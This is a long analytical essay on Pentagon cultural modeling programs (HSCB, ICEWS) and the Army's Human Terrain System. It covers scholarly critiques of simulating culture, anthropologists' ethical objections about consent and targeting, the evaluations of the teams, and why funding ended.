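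### People who act for reasons

Mark Bevir, a political theorist at the University of California, Berkeley, took the argument further in another essay for the Santa Fe workshop. Unlike physical objects, people act on their beliefs about the world, so a social scientist has to interpret other people's interpretations. Bevir adds that a belief makes sense only as part of a web of other beliefs. For example, if two people say they want a strong state, one may want honest courts and the other stricter public morals.

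Bevir's main example is the British worker who votes Labour. Suppose that 60 of 100 working-class voters support the party: 30 because they expect it to serve workers' interests, 20 out of attachment to its symbols, and 10 out of concern for social justice. A model with the rule "60 percent of workers vote Labour" may predict accurately for years. Then the party drops its promises to workers but keeps its old songs and banners. If the first group leaves, support falls to 30, a drop that could not have been predicted from the rule. For Bevir, a correlation like this is only more data, and explaining it requires a story about what the voters believed and why.

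Bevir concludes that social scientists can offer only informed conjectures, not predictions, because people may always reinterpret their traditions in ways nobody foresaw. This seems too strong. Most people rarely rethink their politics, and the Labour rule would have predicted votes better than chance at every election until the party changed. But Bevir's point helps explain when such rules fail. They work while people's reasons stay the same, so they are least reliable during the upheavals that a commander most wants to foresee.

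Bevir thought that models' output could add to the range of stories that officials consider, provided that the officials also learned what people believed from interviews, texts and direct observation. Albro likewise told the National Research Council workshop that models could help officials discuss a situation.

The anthropologist Anna Simons makes a stronger claim in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Non-Western Threats and the Social Sciences* (2014), that Westerners cannot model non-Western minds and that no method can accurately capture contingency, the way events depend on chance and circumstance. Simons suggests that the Pentagon may already be doing the best that science allows with "pattern of life" targeting, in which analysts follow a person's daily routine. Simons would spend less on ever more comprehensive methods and more on promising commanders and analysts who already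 have a feel for the non-Western world.

The recommendation to hire Westerners with an affinity for Yemen or Somalia is easier to defend than the claim that Western minds cannot grasp non-Western ones. If the claim were true, those hires would achieve little. Simons could answer that a person may understand a society through long acquaintance without being able to write that understanding down as code, much as someone can recognize a friend's walk but not describe it. This is plausible, but the difficulty has little to do with being Western. A Yemeni programmer would have the same trouble writing down what he or she knows about Yemen, and Bevir's hardest cases are British voters. "Non-Western" also groups together peoples who may have no more in common with one another than with Americans, which is a bigger simplification than those in most of the models.

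### What better models could fix

David Sallach, a sociologist at Argonne National Laboratory, accepted much of this criticism but still wanted to build models. In another of the essays published by McNamara and colleagues, he noted that someone must decide when even a written law applies, and that people regularly fight over the decision. A list of stable rules is therefore a poor basis for a model of society. Sallach proposed that the simulated people should interpret events, dispute one another's interpretations and change their minds. He called meaning "indexical" because it depends on who is speaking, when and where, as the meaning of the word "here" does.

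The soldiers who searched the elder's house in the earlier example can show what this would involve. They return with a gift. Residents who take it as an apology raise their support by 0.3, and residents who take it as a bribe lower theirs by 0.2. If p is the share who see an apology, average support changes by

0.3p − 0.2(1 − p) = 0.5p − 0.2.

The gift raises support only if more than 40 percent of the villagers see it as an apology. At first, half of them do, and support rises by 0.05. Then a cleric persuades a fifth of the village to take the other view. The share who see an apology falls to 30 percent, and the same gift lowers support by 0.05.

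Sallach also says that simple models miss the order of events. In a model that only adds up effects, a raid followed by a gift gives the same total as a gift followed by a raid. Villagers would probably see a gift after a raid as an apology and a gift before a raid as a trick. A modeler can allow for this by letting p depend on what has already happened.

Sallach also warns that some opinions are partly caused by what they are supposed to explain. He cites a study by Wlezien, Franklin and Twiggs, which found that researchers had exaggerated how much voters' views of the economy influence their votes, because voters tend to approve of the economic policies of candidates they already like. The Amarah model treated satisfaction with public services as a result of beliefs about who was improving them. Residents who already disliked the Iraqi government may have thought less of its water supply,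 regardless of the water's quality. A model can include influence in both directions, but it then needs better data to separate the two effects.

Designs like these meet several of Albro's objections. The simulated villagers disagree, they share beliefs unevenly, and a public argument can change what an act means. Other researchers have built parts of such a design:

- Taylor and Stoltz (2020) extended to written text a method that sorts people into classes by the pattern of their answers. It assumes that members of a society share its mental patterns unevenly, so it does not begin with one culture per country.
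- Ellinas, Allan and Johansson (2017), in *Dynamics of organizational culture*, gave each simulated member of an organization a network of connected beliefs. The members try to keep their beliefs consistent while also responding to social pressure, which is closer to Bevir's webs than a list of separate opinions is.
- Bos, Greenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Sociocultural Modeling in the Social Identity Look-Ahead Simulation*, describe a defense model built around social identity. A model that gives each person several identities avoids the single, fixed group identity that the National Academies criticized.

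Sallach conceded in 2010 that models whose agents work out meanings for themselves were rare. He wanted to shift the burden of proof to developers who write fixed rules, who would have to show that people in the real society reliably follow them. Few of the Pentagon's developers could have done so, for the same reasons that validation in general was so hard.

Extracting culture from text also has defenders. Van Holt, Johnson and colleagues (2013), in *Rapid Ethnographic Assessment for Cultural Mapping*, found that a semi-automatic method gave the best balance of precision and recall. It let researchers code far more text than people could read in the same time, and they could correct the software's dictionaries when they noticed errors. Carley co-wrote the paper, as did Jeffrey Johnson, the quantitative anthropologist who had led the Santa Fe discussion of Albro's essay.

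Their result is a fair reply to the complaint that software misreads texts, but it only partly answers Albro, because precision and recall measure how well a method finds the themes on a list. If the list includes "tribal loyalty" but not "unpaid wages," the software may find every mention of the tribe and miss that the villagers are angry about their wages. Researchers who show the list to local people first are more likely to notice the gap.

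Three of the criticisms therefore apply only to poor models. A developer does not have to assign one set of core values to a whole population, score every belief as for or against something, or take categories from military doctrine without consulting local people. The Pentagon's developers did all three at times, and the last was the hardest to give up because their customers were used to the doctrine.

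### What no model could fix

Better design would not have removed every difficulty. In the example of the gift, somebody had to write down "apology" and "bribe" as possible meanings before the simulation began. Real villagers might decide overnight that the gift marks the elder as an informer, so that accepting it puts his life in danger. A simulation can represent arguments over the listed meanings and combine them, but it cannot produce a meaning that the modeler has not thought of, however long it runs. This part of Bevir's argument applies to every cultural model, including the kind Sallach wanted.

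A common vocabulary has a similar drawback. The two teams that counted the tribe could solve their problem by agreeing that everyone born into it is a member. But the tribe's own people may disagree about who belongs, and the code book would treat the question as settled. Numrich and Tolk are right that nobody can combine data without shared definitions, but Albro is also right that a definition can hide a dispute. A careful team would have to record both the definition it chose and the people who reject it.

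All models also leave things out. Turnley compared building a model to choosing an analogy, which reveals one part of the world and hides another. An ethnographer's book also leaves things out, because its author decides which quarrels to describe, and the village keeps changing after the book is published. But readers can find and dispute a doubtful passage in a book more easily than a doubtful weight in a program.

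How much a model's omissions matter depends on what the user wants to do with it. Silverman (2010), in *Systems Social Science*, distinguishes scientific inquiry from design inquiry, and places work on models of societies in the second group, which aims to help organizations understand and solve practical problems. On this view, a model can be useful even if it leaves out most of a culture. Bevir discusses traffic jams, which some of his opponents offer as proof that social scientists can ignore people's reasons. An engineer who only wants to time the traffic lights can manage with a count of the cars, but getting people to take the bus requires finding out why they drive.

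The electricity formula is useful in the same limited way. It can show a commander that a city expects more power than it gets, but it cannot predict how residents will react to a promise of twelve hours a day. The promise might calm them, or it might raise their expectations and make the next power cut worse. Turnley told the National Research Council workshop that models of societies might help with strategy by laying out a range of possible futures. She did not believe that a model would ever predict for an officer the results of attacking a particular village or giving it soccer balls.

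## Why did many anthropologists refuse to take part?

Albro and Bevir doubted that a computer could represent a culture, but the larger dispute between anthropologists and the Pentagon was about whether military research might harm the people who answered the researchers' questions. That concern could lead anthropologists to refuse to take part even if they thought a computer could represent a culture. The dispute centered on the Human Terrain System, the Army program that attached social scientists to units in Iraq and Afghanistan.

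### What the teams did

On February 7, 2007, the first team, which had five members, joined a brigade of about 3,000 soldiers in Khost, in eastern Afghanistan. Sims writes in *The Human Terrain System* that the team's job was to give the commander useful knowledge of the local society and help the staff use it in their plans. The Army already had Civil Affairs units, which repaired infrastructure and assessed farming, and Psychological Operations units, which delivered messages to the population. Neither did detailed research among civilians and reported it directly to the brigade's staff.

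The original design called for a team leader, usually a serving or retired officer; a cultural analyst with a degree in anthropology or sociology; a specialist who knew the region and its language; and two people with a background in military intelligence. The team was to collect information on local leaders, kinship, trade and farming, mostly by talking to residents and officials.

Some of what the teams learned was simple. In the spring of 2011, a team member named Ryan Evans crossed a wheat field in Helmand with a British patrol that was avoiding the footpaths because of bombs. Sims recounts that an Afghan man shouted at them in Pashto that the British had told farmers to grow wheat instead of poppies and were now walking through it.

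The teams were supposed to store their findings in software called Mapping the Human Terrain, or MAP-HT, so that the next brigade would not have to start again. It had hundreds of categories of cultural data and could display them on maps. Defense Update's *Information Systems Help Warfighters Grasp the Human Terrain* reported that the contractor BAE Systems was developing it, using parts of the Army's main intelligence system to manage and retrieve data. The historian Brian Price (2017), in *Human Terrain at the Crossroads*, writes that MAP-HT was cumbersome and failed to connect with the Army system or with the Palantir software that the Marines used.

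### The ethical objections

In October 2007 the executive board of the American Anthropological Association (2007) announced that it disapproved of the program. Nobody at the Association had yet studied the teams systematically, so the board relied on public information and advice from some members who had been looking into military work. The program had better answers to some of the board's objections than to others.

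The Association's code of ethics required researchers to get voluntary, informed consent, which means that villagers must know who is asking and why, and must be free to refuse. Team members traveled with soldiers, often in uniform and sometimes armed, and a villager may talk to such a group because refusing seems dangerous. Steve Fondacaro, the retired colonel who managed the program, replied that it followed the Pentagon's rules on research with human subjects. But a villager can still be afraid to refuse when a researcher follows every rule about consent forms. The program was also slow to address consent. Zenia Helbig, a former member, said that four months of training had included no discussion of it. In *HTS Director's Message*, published in the Army intelligence bulletin MIPB, the program's later director dated its procedures for ethical certification to after July 2010, more than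 three years after the team reached Khost.

**Harm to informants.** The code also required anthropologists to do no harm to the people they studied, but team members had duties to their brigade as well. Suppose a woman tells a researcher that her cousin is hiding weapons for the Taliban, who have threatened his children. If the researcher tells the brigade, soldiers may kill the cousin, but if the researcher keeps quiet, the weapons may be used to kill soldiers. Training can't remove this conflict between the code, which favors protecting the cousin, and the job, which favors protecting the brigade.

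The board feared that commanders would use the teams' information to choose whom to attack. Montgomery McFate, by then the program's chief architect, answered that the military had a separate intelligence apparatus for finding enemies and that the social scientists had some discretion over their data. *The Truth About Human Terrain Teams* (Davies 2013) reports that some commanders did demand help with targeting and that the teams refused. It also reports that only a tiny minority of commanders valued cultural knowledge solely for targeting.

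Other parts of the Pentagon hoped to use the information in combat. A budget document said that MAP-HT should help expose the networks that planted roadside bombs, and that commanders would use its information "as an element of combat power." A senior official's slides from February 2007 said that mapping the human terrain "enables the entire kill chain," the steps from finding an enemy to striking. Under the Army's early plan, the governments of Iraq and Afghanistan would also receive the databases, which they could use to find their own opponents. A team could refuse a direct request for information, but once its report on a village's families was in the brigade's files, an intelligence officer could read it without asking.

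Secrecy was a problem because anthropologists are supposed to tell people who they are and publish what they find. McFate and Fondacaro wanted the work to be unclassified so that universities could use it. But a brigade's plans are secret, and the program's deputy director acknowledged that this limited what a member could write about them. Brian Price, who thought the program worth preserving, says that nearly all its material was marked at least "For Official Use Only" and that much of it was classified as secret. He says this virtually ended any chance of collaboration with universities.

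Some anthropologists objected that the program could endanger other fieldworkers. If people abroad came to associate anthropology with the US Army, they might mistake an anthropologist with no military connection for a spy, and might punish the people who talked to that anthropologist. This objection would apply even to a perfectly run team, because the harm comes from the program's reputation.

The board's statement also condemned the war, calling it "widely recognized as a denial of human rights." Readers who supported the war could dismiss that part, but they still had to answer its other objections, because consent is no less doubtful when an occupation is just.

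### What the Association's commission found

The Association had formed a commission on work with the military and intelligence agencies in late 2006. Its members included Albro, Laura McNamara of Sandia and David Price, an anthropologist who became one of the program's best-known critics. In the commission's first report, Goodman, Price and colleagues (2007) saw both opportunities and risks in such work and did not recommend that anthropologists avoid it. They wanted anthropologists to distinguish between kinds of work, such as teaching a class at a military college and questioning villagers at gunpoint.

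The commission then studied the Human Terrain System for about a year. ASIS International's *Anthropology and the Army* (2010) describes dozens of interviews with current and former participants, especially team members. The commission looked at their training, their relations with the units they joined, and how they collected and stored data.

The commission's report, released in December 2009, concluded that the program was meant to serve as research, a source of intelligence and a weapon against insurgents, and that these purposes were irreconcilable. A researcher's duty to protect the people who supply information conflicts with an intelligence officer's job of passing it on. The program was part of a Pentagon intelligence organization, and the commission saw "a significant likelihood" that its data would end up in military intelligence, whether or not anyone intended it. The commission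 advised the Association to tell job seekers that the work was incompatible with the discipline's ethics. It also objected to letting the program define what "anthropology" meant inside the Pentagon.

This was better evidence than the board had in 2007, because the commission had questioned people who did the work. It supports the claim that the program could not keep research and intelligence apart, but does not show how often an interview led to an attack, which outsiders had little way to find out.

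Albro, who chaired the commission by then, did not oppose all work with the military. But he told ASIS International that carrying a weapon and asking questions at the front made a social scientist's other obligations "sort of impossible" to meet. The blog Circling the Lion's Den (2009) quotes the commission's warning that the spread of similar programs in the military should be a "source of concern" to any organization that expects its members to follow professional standards.

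### The Network of Concerned Anthropologists

In the summer of 2007, anthropologists including David Price and Roberto González of San José State University formed the Network of Concerned Anthropologists. More than 1,000 anthropologists signed its pledge not to take part in counterinsurgency. The commission had asked whether anthropologists could do a particular job ethically, but the Network rejected the job's purpose. Its members regarded the occupations as colonial and accused the program of turning anthropology into a weapon.

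González argued mainly from the Vietnam War. An Army article had introduced the Human Terrain System as "a CORDS for the 21st century" without mentioning the Phoenix Program, which grew out of CORDS. CORDS was a program for winning over South Vietnamese villagers with aid and security. Phoenix used local informants to identify suspected communists for imprisonment or assassination. In 1967, intelligence staff entered 3,000 names into an IBM computer. By González's account, Phoenix had killed more than 26,000 people, including civilians, by 1972.

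The comparison shows that a database built in the name of winning people over can become a list of people to kill, but it is weaker evidence of what the Human Terrain System was doing. González was careful to write mostly about possible uses, such as the CIA or the Afghan army searching a database for suspects, although he also thought the Army had probably created the program for espionage. He later reported, in CounterPunch's *The Rise and Fall of the Human Terrain System*, that at least one employee had supported interrogations in Afghanistan.

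Anthropologists had not always taken this view. When Franz Boas, a founder of American anthropology, complained that colleagues had used research as a cover for spying in the First World War, the Association censured him rather than the spies. In 1941 it offered its members' skills to the war effort. Sagram (2018), in *The Study of Human Behaviour in Post-9/11 War*, attributes the change to the end of the colonial empires, Cold War controversies, and anthropologists' realization that officials had used their predecessors' research to control the people it described. The Association adopted its ethics code in 1971, a few years after Project Camelot.

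### The case for taking part

McFate answered that refusing to take part also harms people. Soldiers who misread a village will still patrol it, and they may shoot people whom a better-informed patrol would have talked to. An anthropologist who stays home avoids complicity but does nothing for those people. The Association replied that anthropologists could improve policy by publishing what they knew and debating it openly. That is reasonable for questions of strategy, but it does little for a captain who needs to know within days why the people of one valley have stopped coming to the district center.

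Fondacaro's favorite example came from northern Iraq, where there had been many bomb attacks before a provincial election. Team members learned that people in a Sunni enclave felt shut out of the vote because most polling stations were in the Shia south. The team proposed buses, the provincial government paid for them, and by Fondacaro's account the election passed without violence.

Davies gives two cases from Afghanistan. One team member traced a network of irrigation workers who kept a district's economy going, and persuaded the unit to stop interfering with them. Another found that the Army's purchases of building material for a base had raised local prices so much that residents thought the soldiers were trying to starve them. Neither team member was an expert on Afghanistan. In both cases the command changed its procedures, and it is hard to see whom the information could have harmed.

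Members also complained that their critics had never seen a team at work. Pierce and Kerr (2012), who served on one, point out that most writing about the program came from people without direct experience of it. The complaint is fair, but members could not easily know what happened to a report after their team handed it over.

Some in the military opposed the program for reasons unrelated to research ethics. In *All Our Eggs in a Broken Basket* (2009), Connable, a Marine officer who specialized in the Middle East, argued that hiring outsiders was undermining the military's own cultural training. He wanted the services to develop experts in uniform. Fondacaro compared relying on uniformed experts to relying on medics when the patient needed a doctor.

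### What the evaluations measured

Researchers studied the teams at least four times. Faculty from the military academy at West Point visited Iraq in 2008, the Center for Naval Analyses produced a report in 2010 that Congress had ordered, the Institute for Defense Analyses finished a draft in 2011, and a group at the National Defense University published a book in 2013. All four studies relied on interviews with commanders and found that a majority valued their teams. Commanders said the teams had helped reduce the use of force and improve relations with local leaders.

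The evaluators varied in their independence from the program. Davies, who cites these studies to defend the program, co-wrote the last of them. The West Point group prepared its report for the intelligence office of the command that ran the program. In *Human Terrain System (HTS)*, the contractor NSI advertises that it oversaw development of the program's software toolkit and served on its assessment team. However, the study that Congress ordered reached the same basic result as the others.

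A bigger problem is that a commander's opinion cannot show what a team caused. If attacks in a brigade's area fall from 40 a month to 30 after its team arrives, the commander may well give the team some of the credit. But if attacks also fall from 40 to 29 in a neighboring area without a team, the cause is probably something else, such as the weather, a truce or extra troops. Supporters often said that the first team had sharply reduced combat operations in Khost, but González wrote that officials had not answered requests for the data behind this claim. Brian Price accepts that the teams' contributions are hard to quantify.

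Commanders' testimony is good evidence of whether a briefing changed their plans, but it is almost no help in judging the ethical objections. A brigade commander would not normally learn that the Taliban had beaten a farmer for talking to a team, and a commander who had used a team's report to plan a raid might count the report as a success.

The teams also had mixed results. González cites an Army investigation in which many brigade commanders considered them ineffective. Davies acknowledges that some teams had unqualified members and "toxic leadership," and a good team could shrink to one person as people rotated out. Many teams spent their time compiling basic village profiles, which one commander compared to fighting a forest fire with a squirt gun.

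### Management, cost and closure

The program was supposed to start with five teams and $20 million. Within a year, commanders' demand had raised the requirement to 26 teams and the cost to more than $100 million a year. Green (2015) reports in *Turnaround* that the program hired many people without interviewing them and paid deployed contractors between $250,000 and $400,000 a year. In Green's account, some hires were excellent, but others lacked basic research skills, and some teams considered their analysts fit only to wash vehicles.

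Then a new agreement with Iraq placed American contractors under Iraqi law. The program gave its 150 team members until the end of May 2009 to become government employees or go home, and more than a third of the deployed workforce quit. One soldier with no training in civilian pay kept the timesheets for those who stayed. Many of them regularly claimed more than 12 hours a day, seven days a week.

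Attacks killed three members, Michael Bhatia, Nicole Suveges and Paula Loyd, between May 2008 and January 2009. Another member was charged with murder for shooting an Afghan man in revenge for an attack on a colleague.

These failures also bear on the ethical argument, because a program that did not interview its recruits could hardly have known whether they would protect an informant. In 2010, after Congress had withheld tens of millions of dollars, the Army replaced Fondacaro with a serving colonel, Sharon Hamilton. Green credits the new management with written rules, stricter hiring and 61 percent fewer dropouts from training, and says a 2014 Army audit confirmed the improvement. Better management could address the complaints about timesheets and training, but it could not make villagers free to refuse an armed visitor.

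The program ended on September 30, 2014, without an announcement. González learned the date the following year, when an Army spokesman confirmed it by email. In CounterPunch, he puts the total cost at more than $725 million, while Green and Brian Price put it at close to $800 million.

The program probably ended mainly because American troops withdrew. Its teams served brigades at war, and as the brigades left, no other command would pay for the teams. González also points to bad press, a hostile congressman, and the disgrace of General David Petraeus, the program's most powerful supporter. The anthropologists' opposition did not stop the program quickly. It had about six teams when the Association condemned it in 2007, and more than 500 employees in 2010.

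The Center for Naval Analyses found very few anthropologists in the program in 2010, and the opposition may have been one reason. But war and hostile governments had kept most researchers out of Iraq and Afghanistan for years, so the Army would have struggled to find qualified people even if the Association had approved. A small remnant of the program, the Global Cultural Knowledge Network at Fort Leavenworth in Kansas, kept the library of reports.

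### Did the interviews feed the models?

Modelers wanted the teams' data. In 2007 Barry Silverman, whose group built NonKin Village, called human terrain data invaluable for making simulated factions and leaders more realistic. According to an early description of the HSCB program from the same year, its models would combine data on recent insurgent activity with cultural, political and economic data from anthropologists working for the Pentagon.

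These documents show a plan but don't prove that anyone carried it out. González himself noted that Silverman did not appear to have received any of the data. The faults of MAP-HT would have made sharing it difficult, and the best-documented models used other sources: ICEWS used news reports, and the simulation of Amarah used Army documents and officers' experience. A few of the teams' interviews may have reached a model through such Army documents, but that is a guess.

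So the objections to the teams do not automatically apply to the models. How far they apply depends mainly on where a model's data came from and what its users did with the output:

| Objection | Model built on the teams' interviews | Model built on published news |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Applies in full | Mostly does not apply, since nobody questions a villager |
| Harm to informants | Applies if the data identify a person or village | Slight, unless the news names sources |
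| Targeting | Applies | Applies if the output singles out people or groups |
| Secrecy | Applies | Applies if the Pentagon keeps the methods or results secret |
| Danger to other fieldworkers | Applies | Weaker, since the modelers need not visit the country |

The objection to targeting applies most easily to computer models. González warned that agents might one day use cultural profiles to strike people whom a model rated as probable insurgents, before they had done anything. Such a model could rate people without interviewing anyone. By 2014, González had turned his criticism toward predictive modeling, and he wrote that many Pentagon planners preferred phone records, sensors and drone cameras to human social scientists. A villager can try to mislead an armed stranger who asks about the neighbors, but may never know that a computer has drawn conclusions from phone records.

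## What reached users, and why did the programs end?

The HSCB Modeling Program had paid for about 100 projects and made 20 handovers to military users by the time it closed in 2013. Boiney and Foster list them in the program's closing report. Both worked for MITRE, the program's systems engineer, which had helped lead the handovers and built some of the tools, so MITRE was partly judging its own work.

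### Twenty handovers

The products were of several kinds:

| Kind of product | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Software tools | 9 | A wiki for Marine civil affairs units; a planner for leaflets and broadcasts; animated characters for training |
| Models | 6 | The worldwide version of ICEWS; V-SAFT; a model for mapping armed groups in Africa |
| Studies and other information | 4 | Afghanistan's opium economy; surveys of religious fundamentalism; lessons from Soviet archives on the Afghan war |
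| Method of analysis | 1 | A way to forecast migration, for US European Command |

Regional commands, each responsible for American operations in one part of the world, received seven of the 20. The NATO-led force in Afghanistan and an Army analysis center each received three. Most of the rest went to special operations forces and the Marine Corps.

A fifth of the projects is a smaller share than the 2006 study that led to the program had planned for. Its cost estimates were based on half of applied research projects and three-quarters of more advanced ones reaching users. The comparison is a little unfair, because some projects were meant only to develop theory and others were still running in 2013. But the share that led to a handover may have been even lower, at about one in six. *Sociocultural Behavior Analysis and Modeling Technologies for a Phase 0 World* (Schmorrow, 2013), a briefing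 for Pacific Command, counted 125 projects at companies, universities and government laboratories.

The program's managers also defined a handover loosely. The standard route was into a program of record, whose budget could keep a product running. But such programs often fixed their delivery schedules a year or more ahead, and few had a stated need for cultural analysis. The managers therefore also accepted placing a tool in a laboratory, a test site or an exercise, passing on data or a method, or supplying a model that a command could run on its own system. Two of the three tools that went to the Army analysis center, for example, were for a war game. One of them picked the simulated enemy's tasks for the coming week, which gave the players more time to plan. Schmorrow's list of handovers also includes CADSIM, a planning tool that its developer had begun only in 2012 and had not finished.

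Only one of the 20 entries lists a program of record as the recipient. iSENT, the part of ICEWS that estimates public opinion from blogs, tweets and Facebook posts, was to go to US Strategic Command's Integrated Strategic Planning and Analysis Network. The handover had not happened when the closing report came out in May 2013, and Lockheed Martin's team expected to complete it in the fall of 2014.

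Another part of ICEWS, iTRACE, which displays trends in event data, was already running on two of the government's classified networks by July 2012. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Human Social Culture Behavior (HSCB) Modeling Advanced Development* (2013), a budget document, also records a handover to a program of record in fiscal 2012. The forecasting component, iCAST, was due to follow in the fall of 2013. The Marine Corps planned to build a small acquisition program around the wiki, starting in the summer of 2014.

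The products with the most secure futures, iTRACE and the wiki, were therefore not cultural models. iTRACE counts reported events and the wiki organizes what marines enter on their phones, so neither relies on a theory of what a population values.

The best evidence of use is for ICEWS. In 2012 more than 230 people from the regional commands, the intelligence agencies and the State Department had access to it through an unclassified server at Southern Command, which covers Latin America. According to Schmorrow, staff in many of Southern Command's directorates used ICEWS, and staff also used it to prepare the commander's travel book. General Douglas Fraser of Southern Command said, "W-ICEWS is my ISR," meaning that it did for him what intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance did for other commanders.

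In Afghanistan, seven organizations combined their methods to help NATO analysts study social networks, with a two-week deadline for each request. Carnegie Mellon University supplied software that drafted a network for an analyst to review, and Los Alamos National Laboratory used financial data to suggest missing links. Boiney and Foster's table of the project's benefits lists what each method could do but doesn't report what the analysts found with it.

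All this shows that people used some of the tools, but not that anyone made a better decision as a result. A person with an ICEWS account might have opened it every morning or only once. A general's praise is weak evidence for the same reason that brigade commanders' praise of their Human Terrain teams was.

The list of 20 also leaves out some success with CultureGear, training software that the developers had tested on cadets in a controlled experiment. The command that trains Army officers at universities was using CultureGear's self-assessment, and the Army's special warfare school planned to adopt the software over the next three years.

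### What 15 officials thought

Boiney and Foster asked 15 officials how far the Pentagon had closed the gaps identified in 2006. The 15 were research managers in the armed services, staff of the Office of the Secretary of Defense and science advisers at the commands. They rated both progress since 2006 and current capability, from 1 (very strong) to 5 (very weak). The published ratings cover 74 areas, and averaging them within each of the six domains gives these results:

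| Domain | Areas | Progress since 2006 | Capability in 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 7 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Generating data | 7 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Managing data | 11 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Visualization | 20 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Theory | 8 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| Modeling | 21 | 3.6 | 3.8 |

Modeling was the HSCB program's main subject but made the least progress. The most progress was in training, which received only about 9 percent of the program's money. The armed services were also paying for cultural training, so most of that improvement may have had nothing to do with the program.

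The officials rated capability as better than the midpoint of 3 in only one of the 74 areas, the use of surveys and ethnographic assessments to find out what villages, cities and regions needed. That area scored 2.8, on a scale where lower is better. Computer models that predict the behavior of individuals and groups scored 4.1, as did engines for agent-based simulation. Tools for sensing instability in a country or region, the task ICEWS was built for, did somewhat better, with 3.1 for progress and 3.6 for capability.

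Few of the 15 can have known all 74 areas well, and Boiney and Foster do not explain how they chose them. Officials who had managed the research had a reason to report progress, but they also had a reason to report remaining gaps, which could help justify the next budget. Schmorrow used the ratings for both purposes, telling Pacific Command that the 2006 study would suggest great progress but that the "same recommendations could be made, plus more."

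### From $198 million to nothing

In 2008 the Pentagon planned to spend $198 million on the program over six years, with steep increases in the last two. Most of the added money was for turning prototypes into finished products, since the 2006 study had found that this work had no funding. Instead, spending leveled off in fiscal 2009 at just over $20 million a year, by Boiney and Foster's account, and totaled about $121 million, 39 percent less than planned.

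The gap between recommended and actual spending was widest for maturing prototypes, the stage closest to the user. The 2006 study had recommended $99 million for this stage, and the program spent about $30 million. The limited budget was therefore part of the reason there were few handovers.

Pentagon officials often take money from programs that cannot use it in time. By December 2012, this program had committed all its fiscal 2012 funds and spent three-quarters of them, so slow spending was not the problem.

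The program had three budget lines, for applied research, advanced development and prototypes. Two February 2012 documents from the Office of the Secretary of Defense, *Human Social Culture Behavior (HSCB) Modeling Applied Research* and *Human Social Culture Behavior (HSCB) Modeling Advanced Development*, show how the first two shrank. Congress cut $2.5 million from the two lines in fiscal 2011 and another $11 million in fiscal 2012, the latter a third of what the Pentagon had requested for them. The Pentagon then cut its own plans for fiscal 2013 from $37.8 million to $15 million. Officials also dropped a project to help platoons and squads collect cultural data.

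But they did not plan to close the program. The same documents projected modest increases through 2017. Fourteen months later, in the budget of April 2013, the Pentagon requested nothing for 2014 or any later year. These are the totals for the three lines, in millions of dollars:

| Fiscal year | Budget of February 2012 | Budget of April 2013 | Later budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 28.6 | 26.8 | – |
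| 2013 | 20.1 | 20.1 | 16.5 |
| 2014 | 20.6 | 0 | 6.0 |
| 2015 | 21.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2016 | 21.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 2017 | 22.1 | 0 | 0 |

The official reason, given in the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Human Social Culture Behavior (HSCB) Modeling Applied Research* (2013), was that the Pentagon was moving the funds to "higher priority DoD requirements." The office used the same words for the prototypes line. Officials did not name the requirements or criticize the program's results.

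Congress, not the Pentagon, appears to have added the $6 million for 2014, which was split equally among the three budget lines. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Human Social Culture Behavior (HSCB) Modeling Advanced Development* (2014) labels the advanced development line's $2 million a congressional addition. Officials planned to spend it on ICEWS, to process news daily instead of weekly, add languages, and forecast events for regions within countries. The other two amounts probably came from Congress too, since the Pentagon had requested nothing for any of the lines.

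The prototypes money also went to ICEWS. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Human Social Culture Behavior (HSCB) Modeling Research and Engineering* (2015), Lockheed Martin received $1.96 million of the $2 million in April 2014 for further work on iSENT. The company improved how the software read English and Spanish, added Arabic, and built a feature to flag possible disinformation. Congress thus extended one product for a year, and none of the three lines received money afterward.

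The sudden stop also disrupted the plan for handovers. Schmorrow's briefing, a month before the April budget, shows a schedule for adding products to Strategic Command's planning network each year through 2015. Six were due in the final year, including CADSIM and Draper Laboratory's work with satellite pictures. Developers could still spend money they had already received, but the program had no new funds to finish most of these products.

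### Why this program?

"Higher priority" requirements could explain the end of almost any program. Why officials ranked this one so low is a matter of inference.

Boiney and Foster connect the decline in the HSCB program's funding in fiscal 2013 with sequestration, the automatic cuts that Congress had created in the Budget Control Act of 2011. That could reasonably explain a fall from $20.1 million to $16.5 million, but not a fall to zero. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense* (2013) calculated that Congress would have to cut the 2014 request for national defense by $53.9 billion, or about 9.8 percent, to meet the legal cap. A proportional cut would have left the HSCB program with about $18.5 million. The administration had not reduced its request to fit the cap, so the cap did not force it to drop the program. Tight budgets made officials look for savings, but they still had to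 choose which programs to cut.

**The end of counterinsurgency.** The program began as a response to the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. By 2013 American forces had left Iraq and were withdrawing from Afghanistan, and the Pentagon was turning its attention to Asia. None of the budget documents gives this as a reason for ending the program, but its managers clearly saw the danger. In February 2012 they described the program's purpose as understanding irregular warfare, instability and violent extremism. By April 2013 they had replaced irregular warfare with a "complex global environment" and added aggression and weapons of mass destruction. Schmorrow told Pacific Command that the United States now lived in a "Phase 0 world," using the military's term for shaping a situation before any fighting starts.

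The new argument had some merit, since Southern Command was the most enthusiastic user of ICEWS even though it was fighting no insurgency. But ICEWS had never depended on the wars as heavily as a simulated Iraqi city did. The withdrawal probably damaged the cultural models more than the crisis forecasts. The pattern of funding in 2014 fits that explanation, as does the closure of the Human Terrain System the same year, after its brigades had gone home.

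The explanation with the best support in the documents is that the program lacked a permanent owner. It belonged to a research office under the Secretary of Defense, but the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps buy and maintain most of the military's equipment. Schmorrow wrote that the original plan covered research only through 2013 and that its planners expected the services to take over. The services took over too little of the program. According to Boiney and Foster, they mainly paid for basic research suited to their own priorities, and few had written formal requirements for cultural tools.

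A formal requirement matters because it obliges someone to defend a product when money is short. If an Army radio with an approved requirement loses its funding, the office responsible can point to a need the Army has already accepted. An officer who liked V-SAFT could only say that it had been helpful. The 2006 working group had foreseen this problem and recommended a joint program office to manage all cultural modeling research. It warned that without clear management, even extra money would probably be wasted. The Pentagon improved coordination, but mostly through committees and regular meetings.

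In the February 2012 budget, officials were planning for another four years of the program, so they cut it before its planned end, although Schmorrow's remark might suggest otherwise. The lack of an owner better explains why nobody rescued the program than why officials cut it.

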